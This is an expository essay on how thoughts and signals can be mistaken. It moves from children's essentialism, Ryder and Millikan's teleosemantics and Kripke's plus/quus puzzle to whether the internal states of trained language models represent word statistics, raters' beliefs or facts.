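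In JoVE's version of the experiment, a child scores 3 for saying the animal is still a raccoon and 2 for being unsure, so a high average means the child resists the change. Children readily accept that the tyre has become a shoe, but they tend to resist the idea that the raccoon has become a skunk. As they get older, they move from relying on surface features to using simple theories about what makes an animal the kind it is. *To Be or Not to Be* (2026) reports earlier evidence that children give more weight to the insides of natural things from about the age of four. It extends Keil's method to foods, which can be both natural and processed, with 189 participants in three groups whose average ages were 5.1, 6.7 and 19.3. In a 1998 thesis, Kristen Asplin told such stories to fifteen people in each of three groups: seven-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults. She included species she had invented,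 because people seem able to apply a rule such as "raccoons have raccoon babies" to an animal they have only just heard of.

*Inductive generalization with familiar categories* describes how Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman studied the way children extend new facts. Preschool children and college students learned a hidden fact about an animal, such as a brown squirrel. They then chose whether it was also true of a brown rabbit, which looked more like the squirrel, or of a grey squirrel, which looked less like it. The experimenters named each animal. Both age groups chose the animal of the same kind more often than chance. In *The Development of Induction within Natural Kind and Artifact Categories*, Gelman (1988) notes that children do this from the age of three and a half. In her own studies, children learned facts such as "this apple has pectin inside" and said whether they also held for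 other apples, a banana and a stereo.

These choices may not depend on any belief about kinds. *The influence of label co-occurrence and semantic similarity on children's inductive generalization* describes a rival account on which children generalise to whatever is most similar overall. Hearing the same name for both squirrels may make them seem more alike. Medin and Schaffer's rule, which multiplies similarities, shows how this could work. Suppose the grey squirrel differs from the brown one in colour and outline, with a similarity of 0.2 for each, and the rabbit differs from it only in name, with a similarity of 0.03. The grey squirrel's total is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, and the rabbit's is 0.03. A child following the rule would choose the grey squirrel 57 per cent of the time without any theory about squirrels.

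A later experiment is harder to explain in this way. In *Ontological Constraints in Children's Inductive Inferences*, children judged that an animal looked more like a toy replica than like another real animal of the same category, but they tended to extend a fact about the animal to the other real one. Even so, they may have been attending to a single feature that distinguishes real animals from toys. In another study, described in *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, one group of preschoolers judged which of two animals was the same kind as a third, and another group judged which shared a new property with it. The two groups' choices correlated at 0.97 across the sets of pictures. This is strong evidence that children sort and generalise on the same basis, but that basis could be either kind or similarity.

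The experiments are good evidence that people use concepts for more than matching features. Older children, at least, act as if something unseen makes a raccoon a raccoon. But as *Childhood essentialism* (2025) stresses, essentialism in psychology is a claim about how people think, not about how the world is. People may treat the Indian caste system as natural and unchangeable, for example, but their belief in a hidden difference between castes does not create one.

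The results therefore leave open what children's concepts apply to. As with the child who calls a lion "kitty", a younger child who says that the altered raccoon is a skunk might be misapplying the concept of a skunk or correctly applying a broader one. Both readings predict the same answers at every age. Millikan also argues that a concept of a thing cannot consist of a theory about it, because a person must be able to think about the thing before having a theory about it.

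### How a brain cell could come to stand for cats

Millikan describes what the mechanisms that tune concepts are for, but not how they work. The philosopher Dan Ryder has proposed a mechanism, which *On thinking of kinds* (Ryder, 2006) introduces with an imaginary machine called the automatic scale modeller. The machine takes in an object, makes a mould of it, shrinks the mould, fills it with a material that hardens, and ejects a small copy. If it takes in the aeroplane Spirit of St. Louis, it produces a model of that plane. Nobody has to intend this, since the machine could wander about by itself making models of whatever it came across.

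Such a model represents the object that served as its template, but it represents only the properties the machine is designed to copy, in this case shape. If part of the machine breaks off and leaves a lump on the model's wing, the model misrepresents the wing. It does not misrepresent the plane's density, whatever the model is made of, because the machine is not designed to copy density. If a rock falls in through the exit and dents the model, the result is a faulty model of the plane, not a model of the rock, because the rock did not enter in the way the design requires.

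Ryder thinks that the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain, also builds models, but that these models copy regularities instead of shapes. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, a talk on the same theory, compares the brain's models to an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Someone who knows where the Earth will be in two months can turn the orrery until its Earth is in that position and then read off the position of Venus.

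On Ryder's theory, cells in the cortex learn to make such models as follows:

1. A cell has several main branches, each of which receives signals from many other cells.
2. Each branch adjusts its connections until it tends to contribute the same amount to the cell's output as the other branches.
3. The branches receive different signals, so they can agree regularly only if those signals go together in the world.
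4. Signals that regularly go together usually do so for a reason. Beaks and feathers go together because there are birds.
5. The cell therefore comes to respond to birds, which are the source of the correlation.

Ryder illustrates the adjustment with a cell that has two branches. Branch A receives signals from a detector for green balls and branch B from a detector for whistles.

| What is present | Output of branch A | Output of branch B | Output of the cell | What happens next |
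|---|---|---|---|---|
| A green ball and a whistle | 40 | 40 | 80 | Nothing changes, because the branches agree |
| A green ball alone | 40 | 0 | 40 | Branch A weakens its connection to the green ball detector |

Green balls and whistles are unrelated, so these connections fade. If branch A also receives signals about beaks and branch B signals about feathers, those connections grow stronger instead. A branch can also respond to combinations of features. If one branch responds to either a bird or George Washington but not both, and the other responds to things that are round and silvery, the cell would respond to American quarters.

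This differs from simple association, in which the brain would record one pair at a time, such as flashes with booms. Ryder cites studies in which people were poor at noticing that two features went together unless the correlation was nearly perfect, but became much better when many features went together. The cells also signal each other, so their connections come to match how birds, trees and other things are related. This structural correspondence lets the brain fill in what is missing. For example, a cell tuned to tigers can respond to a footprint or a twitching tail when there is no other sign of a tiger.

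A match is not enough for representation, since a rock might happen to have the same shape as an aeroplane. Ryder adds that natural selection favoured this way of learning because it finds sources of correlation. A source such as a kind of animal has many properties that go together, so a cell that detects a few of them can more easily come to detect others. Ryder can therefore answer the question about helium. If the cell's function is to correspond to whatever explains why certain signs go together, it represents helium and not the list of signs.

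Ryder also explains how a cell can be wrong, which Usher tried to do using probabilities alone. Suppose a cell with five branches is tuning to cats, and a dog that looks like a cat sets it off. Three branches agree and two do not. One of those two adjusts towards the dog, which makes it agree less with the others when the next cat appears. Further cats undo the change. The dog affected the cell but does not help explain why the branches now agree, so it is like the rock that fell into the machine. The cell therefore represents cats, and it misrepresents the next dog that sets it off.

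The two foxes in Joan's past could be like that dog, because their muzzles and tails would have disrupted the agreement between branches. But foxes also have fur and triangular ears, which would have helped some of the branches agree. Ryder allows that a cell is equivocal if two kinds help to explain its success, so he needs a way to decide how much help is enough to count. The cell might instead tune to something cats and foxes share, such as being a furry animal. On his theory, these are questions about Joan's brain and its history, so they may have answers, but nobody can find them yet.

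If something like Ryder's theory is true, a record of what has occurred together can be used to build a model that can be wrong. The strength of a cell's connections depends on past pairings, just as V does in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. But the rule gives no reason why V should match one feature of the world rather than another that it also roughly matches. In Ryder's theory, the function of the learning mechanism and the things that shaped the cell provide that reason. This account, however, depends on a theory of the cortex that may be false. In an outline of his book *Models in the Brain*, Ryder calls any conclusions about how the cortex learns tentative, and presents his own theory as one illustration of how such an explanation could work.

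### Whether a model only has to be good enough

Suppose a hiker finds a rock that happens to be shaped like a friend's house, and uses it to work out where the back door is. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* denies that the rock represents the house, since it matches only by luck. Pesonen instead ties representation to use. A person can use a salt shaker, a pepper mill and a mug to show where three Lithuanian cities are, and in that setting the pepper mill represents Kaunas. It would be pointless to ask whether the pepper mill really represents Kaunas apart from anyone's use of it.

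Scientific models leave things out and add things that are not there, so they are often false as descriptions, but they are still useful. The standard equations for predator and prey numbers, for example, drastically simplify real animals. Pesonen applies this idea to people's mental models. They guide inferences and actions, and on this view they should be judged by whether they are adequate for a purpose, not by whether they are true.

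This pragmatist view allows for a kind of error. Pesonen describes research suggesting that the brain chooses a model to suit the situation, uses it to predict what will happen, and tracks how reliable the predictions are. If they keep failing, the brain switches to another model or builds a new one. It detects an error when a prediction doesn't match an observation, so it does not need to compare its model with the world directly, which it could not do anyway.

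Whether adequacy can replace correctness depends on what adequacy implies about cases like Joan's. She has mistaken the fox in her garden for a cat, and she might want to do several things about it.

| What Joan wants to do | Whether it works to treat the fox as a cat |
|---|---|
| Keep her hens safe by shutting them in | Yes |
| Keep the animal off her seedlings by clapping | Yes |
| Coax the animal indoors | No |
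| Help a neighbour find a lost cat | No |

Her model of the situation is adequate for two of these purposes and inadequate for the other two. But she has made the same mistake about the animal in all four cases, and that mistake explains why some of her plans fail. A pragmatist could say that her model is mistaken because it would fail for many purposes she might have, but one has to know that the animal is a fox to predict which ones. Pesonen accepts something close to this, since a model could hardly support many correct inferences without capturing something important about its target, such as its causal structure.

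The idea of a correct inference raises a further difficulty. Pesonen can replace the truth of the whole model with the success of its predictions, but predictions also have contents, and something has to determine what those contents are. An observation can also be mistaken without producing an error signal. If Joan looks out at dusk and seems to see a cat that isn't there, her observation still agrees with her prediction that the cat will be there.

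The pragmatist is right that a useful model need not match its target in every way. Ryder's theory allows for this, because the automatic scale modeller copies only shape, and its models are not wrong about anything else. Similarly, a mental model might have the function of matching only a few relations, and could distort the rest without being wrong. Pesonen also thinks the pragmatist view is compatible with content based on biological functions, as long as its supporters give up the idea that each representation refers to one definite thing, as Bergman is willing to do for the frog.

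Some categories seem to exist only for a purpose. "Things to save from a house fire" includes photographs, passports and pets, and what belongs in it depends on what someone would want to save. Cats are different because people collect information about them before they know what they will use it for. This fits Pesonen's description of categories as stores of knowledge that people draw on in many situations. Joan may hear today that cats need a certain vaccine and have no use for the fact until she adopts a kitten next year. But it will help her then only if she has stored it as a fact about cats, and none of her present purposes determines which animals are cats.

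## What kind of standard correctness is

When Joan takes a fox for a cat, her thought is incorrect. That may mean only that the thought is false, or it may also mean that she has done something she ought not to have done. Theories that derive content from biological function might explain the first without explaining the second, so it matters which one correctness involves.

### Sorting and prescribing

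Some standards only sort things into groups, such as working and broken thermometers or wet and dry months, while others prescribe what people should do, as a code of conduct does for doctors. A sorting standard alone doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything. For example, a flea whose mouthparts are too blunt to pierce skin is defective, but nobody has a duty to fix them.

Philosophers often call functions "normative". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who base content on functions usually mean only that a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. They think that no "ought" follows without a further premise. They have good reason to claim no more, because they aim to explain content by natural facts, and David Hume warned against deriving claims about what ought to be from claims about what is. If part of what made Joan's thought incorrect was that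 she had done something she ought not to do, a history of natural selection would not seem enough to explain the incorrectness.

A mechanism's purpose can even differ from what is good for the animal. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, describes how rats that fall ill after eating something avoid anything that tastes the same. Suppose a rat eats corn and then falls ill from an unrelated infection. On her account, it now has the biological purpose of avoiding corn, even if it will starve because there is no other food.

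### Plus and quus

In a 1982 book about Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke set out an argument that no fact about a person determines what she means by a word. His main example is addition. Suppose that Joan has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 plus 57, and she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, which Kripke calls "quus":

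x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All of Joan's earlier answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. If she meant quus, she should now say 5.

Joan might reply that she learned a general rule, such as counting out two heaps and then counting everything together. But the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule too, and a further rule for interpreting them would raise the same problem.

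A more promising reply is that Joan means plus because she is disposed to say 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists Kripke's three objections to this as finitude, systematic error and the normative feature of meaning. The finitude objection is that some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, so Joan has no disposition to add them, although they have a sum.

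Systematic error is the problem that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Joan tends to forget to carry when she adds.

| Operation | 12 and 34 | 68 and 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Plus | 46 | 125 |
| Quus | 46 | 5 |
| Adding without carrying | 46 | 115 |

If she means whichever operation fits her dispositions, then she means adding without carrying, and 115 is the right answer. She has made no mistake, just as she made none about the fox on the crude causal theory. Adding that she would correct herself if she checked does not solve the problem because, as Millikan points out, people sometimes miscorrect themselves, especially with long columns of figures, and sometimes accept wrong corrections from others.

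Kripke's remaining objection is that Joan's dispositions determine only what she will say, whereas what she means determines what she should say.

The argument also applies to thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* gives the example of wanting to smoke a Bolivar Number 3. Smoking one satisfies the desire, but smoking a Café Crème does not. If no fact could determine which rule Joan follows when she adds, there may also be no fact about which cigar would satisfy someone's desire, or which animals would make Joan's thought about a cat true.

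### Whether a history of selection answers Kripke

Millikan's answer starts with the male hoverfly, which turns so as to intercept a passing female instead of flying straight at her. The size of his turn depends on the image that she casts on his retina:

turn = angle of the image − one tenth of its speed across the retina ± 180 degrees

If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, the fly should turn by 60 − 10 − 180 = −130 degrees, or 130 degrees in the opposite direction. The fly probably has no inner statement of this rule. Millikan thinks a creature's most basic purposes cannot be ones it states to itself, because it would need a further rule to interpret each statement.

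Millikan then describes a "quoverfly" rule, which is the same as the simple rule except that the male stays where he is if the image moves at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. If no female has ever produced an image moving at that speed, both rules fit every successful chase in the history of the species. But Millikan argues that the exception does not help explain why those chases succeeded. Similarly, if a coat is red and lined with fur, the fur explains why its wearer is warm and the colour does not. So the hoverfly's purpose is to follow the simple rule.

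This standard also accounts for dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose every healthy male hoverfly has a blind spot for images moving at those speeds. Their dispositions would then match the quoverfly rule exactly. But staying still never helped their ancestors mate, so a male that stays still when such a female passes fails to do what his turning mechanism is for. By this standard, every living member of a species could make the same mistake.

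Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise Millikan's view as being that following the quus rule is not why our predecessors survived. Following the plus rule is probably not why they survived either, since natural selection did not favour people for adding large numbers. The answer therefore has to rely on learning, and Millikan's example of rats shows how this might work. A rat that falls ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding soap, even if no rat has ever done so before. Joan may similarly have kept her method of adding because its results agreed with what she got by counting. Addition explains that agreement, and an exception for numbers of 57 or more would be as irrelevant as the colour of the coat. This is a plausible extension of the theory, but it needs an account of how people learn arithmetic, which cannot come from the hoverfly example.

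Millikan also assumes that the exception in quus really is an exception. Someone who treated quus as basic could describe plus as quus with a special rule for large numbers. She replies that natural properties really do differ from artificial ones, and says that she is not trying to defend that part of common sense. Scientists make the same assumption whenever they prefer a simple law to a contrived one that fits the same data. The assumption is reasonable, but a determined sceptic can still reject it.

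### Whether "correct" implies "ought"

Even if selection can determine which answers are correct, it may not explain why Joan should give them. Whether it has to depends on a debate that Kripke's book started. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, argued that meaning is normative because words have conditions of correct use. Many philosophers have understood the argument as follows:

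1. "Green" means green.
2. So it is correct to apply "green" to a thing only if the thing is green.
3. So a speaker ought to apply "green" to a thing only if the thing is green.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) treats the move from 1 to 2 as beyond serious dispute, but the move from 2 to 3 is disputed. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reply that "correct" can be used without implying any prescription. On their view, correctness conditions only divide uses of "green" into two kinds, such as true and false, and showing that speakers ought to prefer one kind takes a further argument.

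Anandi Hattiangadi argues that any "ought" here depends on what the speaker wants. *On Semantic Correctness and Semantic Prescriptions* explains that she finds prescriptions plausible only for people who want to tell the truth or communicate. If Joan tells a burglar that her green safe is red, she says something false but violates no requirement that comes from the meaning of "green". Similarly, if it is raining and Joan wants to stay dry, she ought to take an umbrella, but that does not make facts about the weather normative.

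Defenders of the argument can say that Joan did have an obligation to use the word correctly, and that her need to mislead the burglar outweighed it. Critics ask what would remain of this obligation if neither the speaker nor the listener cared about the truth. Daniel Whiting answers that a false statement would still violate it, though not seriously. But this assumes the obligation exists, which the critics deny.

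The obligation is also difficult to state. Joan cannot have a duty to apply "green" to every green thing, because there are too many of them. A rule that she ought to apply the word only when a thing is green can be read to mean just that she has no duty to apply it to other things, which would leave her free to apply it to red things as well. Whiting suggests that she may apply the word to a thing if and only if it is green. This avoids both problems, but he still needs to show that permission follows from correctness.

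Boghossian makes the original argument more modest in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*. He accepts that correctness does not by itself imply an "ought". For example, someone who means addition by "plus" and wants to mislead her audience ought to give a wrong answer. But he still thinks that calling a belief correct evaluates it as well as classifying it, because a false belief is defective, even when misleading evidence means that the believer ought to have formed it. If a neighbour had just told Joan that a cat was in the garden, she might have been entirely reasonable to take the fox she saw for a cat, but she would still have been wrong.

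A theory based on functions can provide something close to this. When a heart doesn't pump, something has gone wrong, whether or not anyone ought to do anything about it. Boghossian himself doubts that the normativity of correctness matters much to whether natural facts can explain meaning. The problem of Joan forgetting to carry doesn't depend on that normativity either, because a theory that makes 115 the right answer is mistaken about what she means even if she has no duty to add correctly.

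Some philosophers say that the "ought" comes from belief and not from meaning. On this view, Joan ought to believe that a cat is there only if one is. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she could not use this rule to decide what to believe. To apply it, she would first have to decide whether a cat was there, and by then she would already have the belief. If she had decided wrongly, the rule would lead her to keep the false belief. Another proposal compares beliefs to maps, which ought to match the land because that is what maps are for. This "ought" applies to the map and not to a person, so it seems to be another way of describing a function.

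### False without being faulty

Even if correctness sorts thoughts without prescribing them, "false" does not mean "faulty". Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, discuss both a healthy frog that snaps at a shadow and signals that are right by accident. Adding the two ordinary cases, in which a healthy system is right and a faulty one is wrong, gives four combinations. The table uses Millikan's view that the frog's signal means food is there.

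| | Food is there | No food is there |
|---|---|---|
| **The visual system is sound** | A fly sets off the signal, which is true | A shadow sets off the signal, which is false |
| **The visual system is faulty** | The signal misfires just as a fly passes, and is true | An experimenter's hand sets off the signal, which is false |

The shadow, like the pellet, fools a healthy frog. The frog whose signal misfires as a fly passes gets a meal by luck, like a hoverfly that turns the wrong way but is blown back on course by a gust of wind. Frogs with damage to the thalamus really do try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own legs.

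Truth and soundness also explain different things. The frog's tongue hits food this time because a fly is there, however the signal arose. The soundness of the frog's visual system explains why it is likely to catch food in the future.

On Neander's theory, a shadow of the right kind would make the signal true, so falsehood is more closely tied to malfunction. But people can still have false experiences without any malfunction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that her theory seems to count an experience of red as false if something that is not red causes it, as may happen when someone with healthy eyes has an illusion of colour contrast.

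### Whether misfiring amounts to falsehood

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that none of this is falsehood. They accept that natural selection can give an inner state the job of guiding a response to something in the world, and that the state can fail at that job, but they deny that this gives the state content that could be true or false. Mann and Pain give the example of car headlights that come on when a sensor detects that it is getting dark. If a leaf covers the sensor at noon, the lights come on when they should not, but it seems unnecessary to say that the car has a false belief about the time of day. Hutto and Myin think that the frog's signal is similar, and that content that can be true or false arises only with social practices such as making claims.

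Mann and Pain reply that the objection works only against theories that define content as a correlation plus a function. Even if a state had the function of occurring when flies are present, one could still fairly ask why that makes it true or false. Millikan's theory starts from the mapping rule instead, and whether a signal is true by that rule helps explain whether the frog's behaviour succeeds. Mann and Pain ask what else truth would require, and complain that several critics say something is missing without saying what.

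John Haugeland imagined a species of bird that eats butterflies but avoids yellow ones, because most of the poisonous butterflies are yellow. Every bird also reacts the same way to an unusual pattern of red and green stripes, although striped butterflies are usually safe to eat. Haugeland argued that biology gives us no grounds for saying that the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because an individual bird can differ from what is normal for its species but the species as a whole cannot.

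Haugeland may be right about yellow, but on Millikan's theory the birds' reaction is unlikely to mean "yellow". Avoiding yellow butterflies helped their ancestors because the butterflies were poisonous, so the reaction would mean something like "poisonous". Every bird that avoids a harmless striped butterfly would then be making a mistake, even if the whole species does it. Haugeland also thought that a creature with true or false thoughts must be committed to objects behaving consistently, so that it could check a butterfly's colour in more than one way. Mann and Pain answer that such a commitment might itself be a function that learning or culture has established.

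Hutto and Myin also require that a state with content present its object in a particular way, as thoughts about the morning star and the evening star do. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan's theory need not meet this requirement, because she explains such cases without making the way an object is presented part of the content.

Much of the remaining disagreement looks verbal. Both sides agree that the frog's signal has a function, that it corresponds to flies when all goes well, and that it can fail. Mann and Pain call the failure falsehood, and Hutto and Myin do not. The disagreement is more than verbal for infants and animals that seem to have beliefs. If only social practices can produce contents that are true or false, a baby who reaches for a toy that is no longer there has not made a false judgement about it.

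### Experiences that are always wrong

Mendelovici makes almost the opposite objection, that theories like Millikan's leave too little room for falsehood. Every false signal in the table comes with another fault, such as a misleading shadow or a damaged brain. But if nothing has the colours people see, their colour experiences are false without any such fault, which theories like Millikan's almost rule out.

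Mendelovici describes one way such a theory could allow it. Objects might have been coloured in our ancestors' time, when seeing their colours was useful, and have lost their colours since. People's colour experiences today would then be false, because they would still represent the colours that objects used to have. This situation is far-fetched, and it would not last. People now use colour experiences to respond to how surfaces reflect light. As this continued to be useful, later generations' experiences would come to represent how surfaces reflect light, and they would be true again.

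She gives two reasons for wanting a theory to allow more than this. One is that constant error may explain how people behave. They can pick out a dictionary in a dark room by how heavy it feels, but they may also infer that it would be hard to lift on the Moon. If experience falsely presents heaviness as belonging to the dictionary alone, and not to its relation with the Earth, people could still recognize the book because the experience is the same each time, but they would make the wrong inference about the Moon because the experience is false.

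The other reason concerns what a theory of content could prove. Someone could argue as follows:

1. I have experiences of redness.
2. Those experiences are useful in the way that gives experiences their content.
3. If the theory is right, some things are therefore red.

Mendelovici thinks that to learn whether anything is red, we should study the surfaces of objects rather than rely on a theory of how minds represent them.

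A defender of Millikan could reply that colour experiences represent ways of reflecting light and are usually true. People looking at a tomato don't seem to see a way of reflecting light, but they may be unable to tell by looking what their experience represents. Mendelovici accepts that intuitions about content can be wrong. But she argues that introspection, behaviour and studies of the brain also provide evidence about what an experience represents, and that nobody can be sure in advance that this evidence will favour Millikan's theory.

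Kingsbury's reply about childbirth may protect the theory as applied to beliefs. Colour experiences may be more directly connected to what they helped people do, so the objection is stronger for them.

### Whether a creature must be able to notice its mistakes

On Millikan's account, neither the frog nor the hoverfly needs to know that it can be wrong. Donald Davidson, by contrast, argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982) that nobody can have a belief without understanding that beliefs can be mistaken, and so without grasping the difference between true and false beliefs. He thought that creatures acquire this understanding only by communicating in language. One of his arguments concerned surprise. Someone who believes there is a coin in her pocket and finds the pocket empty is surprised because she realises that her belief was false.

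Davidson discussed a dog that chases a cat towards an oak tree. The cat swerves and climbs a different tree, and the dog stands barking up the oak. Most people would say that the dog wrongly thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson thought this description was a convenient way to predict what the dog will do, but that the dog has no such belief.

His requirement also gives an awkward result for young children. In a 1983 experiment, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy who puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and whose mother moves it while he is away. Three-year-olds mostly said that he would look for it in the new place, as if they did not understand that he could have a false belief. But three-year-olds seem to have false beliefs themselves. Millikan's mother, at three, insisted that her clean-shaven father was Uncle Albert. Davidson could answer that a child who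 argues about who someone is already has some grasp of error, which this test is too difficult to reveal. That answer would not work for babies. Boghossian assumes that infants and many animals have beliefs without language, and most people who study them would probably agree.

Mark Bickhard's requirement is easier to meet. He argues that a creature must be able to detect its own errors. If only an observer who knows a frog's evolutionary history can tell that the frog is wrong, the frog can't learn from the error. On his account, a creature represents its surroundings by anticipating what would happen if it acted in certain ways. It can discover an error when it acts and something else happens.

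Bloom's example of babies and dolls shows how the three views differ. A baby sees two dolls go behind a screen, and an experimenter secretly removes one. The table also includes a rat that avoids harmless soap, on the assumption that its aversion involves a state meaning that soap is poisonous.

| Case | Davidson | Bickhard | Millikan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan takes a fox for a cat | Mistaken | Mistaken, because the fox's behaviour can reveal the error | Mistaken |
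| A baby expects two dolls behind the screen | Not a false belief | Mistaken, because the baby can see that one is missing | Mistaken |
| A frog snaps at a pellet | Not a false belief | Mistaken, if the frog can detect that it hasn't caught food | Mistaken |
| A rat avoids harmless soap | Not a false belief | Depends on whether the rat must have a real chance to find out | Mistaken |

The rat is a difficult case for Bickhard because its mistake stops it from eating soap again, which is the only way it could learn that soap is harmless. Bickhard could say that the error is still detectable because the rat would discover it if it did eat some. But if a possible discovery is enough, the requirement excludes far fewer creatures than it first seemed to.

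A creature can also detect a mismatch without being mistaken about the world. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, an animal whose link correctly matches a 50 per cent chance of food still registers a gap between what it anticipated and what happened on every trial. This gap reveals an error only if the animal's anticipation already has a content, such as that food will certainly come, and something other than the detection has to explain why it has that content. Bickhard is probably right that creatures can learn only from errors they can detect, and the same kind of corrective control matters for language models. But that doesn't show that an error has to be detected to be an error. Joan would still have been wrong about the fox if it had slipped away before she opened the door.

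Millikan avoids these difficulties by requiring neither a grasp of error nor an ability to detect it, but her theory then applies very widely. Tyler Burge objects that theories of this kind attribute representations even to plants and bacteria, where talk of representation explains nothing that biology does not already explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also states that arguably every living thing represents something on Millikan's theory. Some of her supporters accept this result. Peter Schulte has proposed a narrower theory, on which a sensory system produces representations only if it can keep track of a feature, such as size, while the stimulation changes. People do this when they see that a cat walking away is not shrinking. This theory would exclude very simple organisms, but an animal with such a system could still be wrong about the size of a cat without ever finding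 out.

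## What the internal states of language models represent

A frog's prey signal has a function because of what similar signals did for earlier frogs. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no such evolutionary history. Engineers make one by adjusting the numbers in a network until it is good at continuing text. If function determines content, the functions of a model's internal states must come from this training or from the people who use the model. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts such sources, arguing that learning and design can give functions to states that reliably guide successful behaviour. This does not settle whether the states are about France, for example, or only about the word "France".

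### How engineers make a language model

A simple way to turn a word into numbers is to count which other words occur near it. The counts form a list, or vector, as in this invented example.

| Word | Times near "fur" | Times near "purr" | Times near "capital" | Similarity to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| fox | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Paris | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

To compare two words, one multiplies their matching numbers, adds the results and divides the total by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For "cat" and "fox" this gives (72 + 6 + 0) / (10 × 9.06), or 0.86. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, traces today's models back to this method and the hypothesis behind it, that the contexts a word appears in can represent its meaning.

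In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues replaced counting with prediction in their Word2vec algorithms, which train a small network to guess missing words from the surrounding text. The strengths of the network's connections, called weights, supply a vector for each word, known as an embedding. These embeddings did better than counts on tests of similarity in meaning. But each word has only one embedding, so "bank" has the same one whether the text is about rivers or money.

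Modern models use a design called the transformer, which represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. At each of many layers, the model adjusts a token's vector to its context by mixing in information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the model can connect "it" with "class". After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a probability.

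In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model predicts each successive token in an enormous collection of text. A standard measure of its error, or loss, is:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5. The loss is then 0.69. An algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then changes the weights to reduce it. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

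In the second stage, fine-tuning, people choose the better of two answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Some engineers train the model on these comparisons directly. Others first train a second network to predict people's choices, then use its scores as a reward.

The weights normally stay fixed after training. The activations, the patterns of numbers that pass through the network, change with every input. Activations are more like Joan's passing thought that a cat is there, and most of the debate is about what they represent.

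### Whether training is a kind of selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training resembles natural selection closely enough to confer functions. Weights that reduce the loss tend to persist while others change, so what the weights achieve explains why the network has them. They think it is irrelevant that genetic mutations are random while the training algorithm moves the weights towards a lower loss, because both processes create a standard for normal and abnormal performance.

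Another difference is that a heart is a copy of earlier hearts, while training repeatedly alters a single network. But learning also alters a single brain, and on Millikan's theory Joan's habit of opening the door when she hears a miaow can acquire a function in her own lifetime. So the lack of ancestors is not a strong reason to deny that a model's states have functions.

Those functions are harder to identify. The Rescorla-Wagner rule also adjusts a link in proportion to an error, but the error does not show what the link ought to match. The pre-training loss has the same limitation. One state might reduce the loss by tracking which words occur together and another by tracking facts about France, and training would reward both.

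*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) argues that theories based on selection became credible by explaining organisms that had to find food and escape danger, and that they lose their explanatory force when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language. On this view, a model's connection to the world derives from the people who rate its answers. This is a reason to expect a model's functions to concern language, but not to think it has no functions.

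Engineers train language models to predict tokens, but Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from this that the models do nothing else. They call this inference the redescription fallacy. Anyone who makes it ignores fine-tuning and treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection, for example, favours whatever increases reproduction, but it has produced animals that can see.

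### States about text and states about belief

Fintan Mallory (2026), in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's theory to an algorithm that produces word embeddings. Umeå University's summary of an earlier talk, also titled *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, identifies the algorithm as Word2vec. Mallory argues that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once, like a hen's food call. In Mallory's account, they describe the contexts in which words appear.

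Mallory also argues that embeddings have the kind of structure that Millikan finds in the bee's dance. Changing one embedding into another changes its content systematically, just as turning the dance changes the place it indicates. In the simplified example above, increasing the second number in the vector for "fox" would make the vector represent "fox" as occurring more often near "purr".

An embedding can be mistaken on this account. Suppose the word "cat" occurs near "flap" in 6 of every 100 passages that contain it, but the embedding learned in training makes the network predict 2 in 100. The embedding is then wrong about the word "cat" but not about cats, even if every passage in the collection is full of falsehoods about them. This leaves open whether the embedding is about the training text or about English more generally, which could differ because a word might have unusual neighbours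 in one collection.

This is a convincing account of Word2vec, which is trained only to predict words from other words. It does not necessarily apply to a chatbot, which is also fine-tuned. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings of answers.

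The case that a state tracks raters' beliefs rather than the facts is clearest when the raters are wrong. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one true and one false answer. They prefer the true answer in 90 pairs, but in the other 10 they share a false belief and prefer the false answer. The algorithm makes the preferred answer more likely all 100 times. A state that tracks what the raters believe would have helped in all 100 cases, compared with 90 for a state that tracks the facts.

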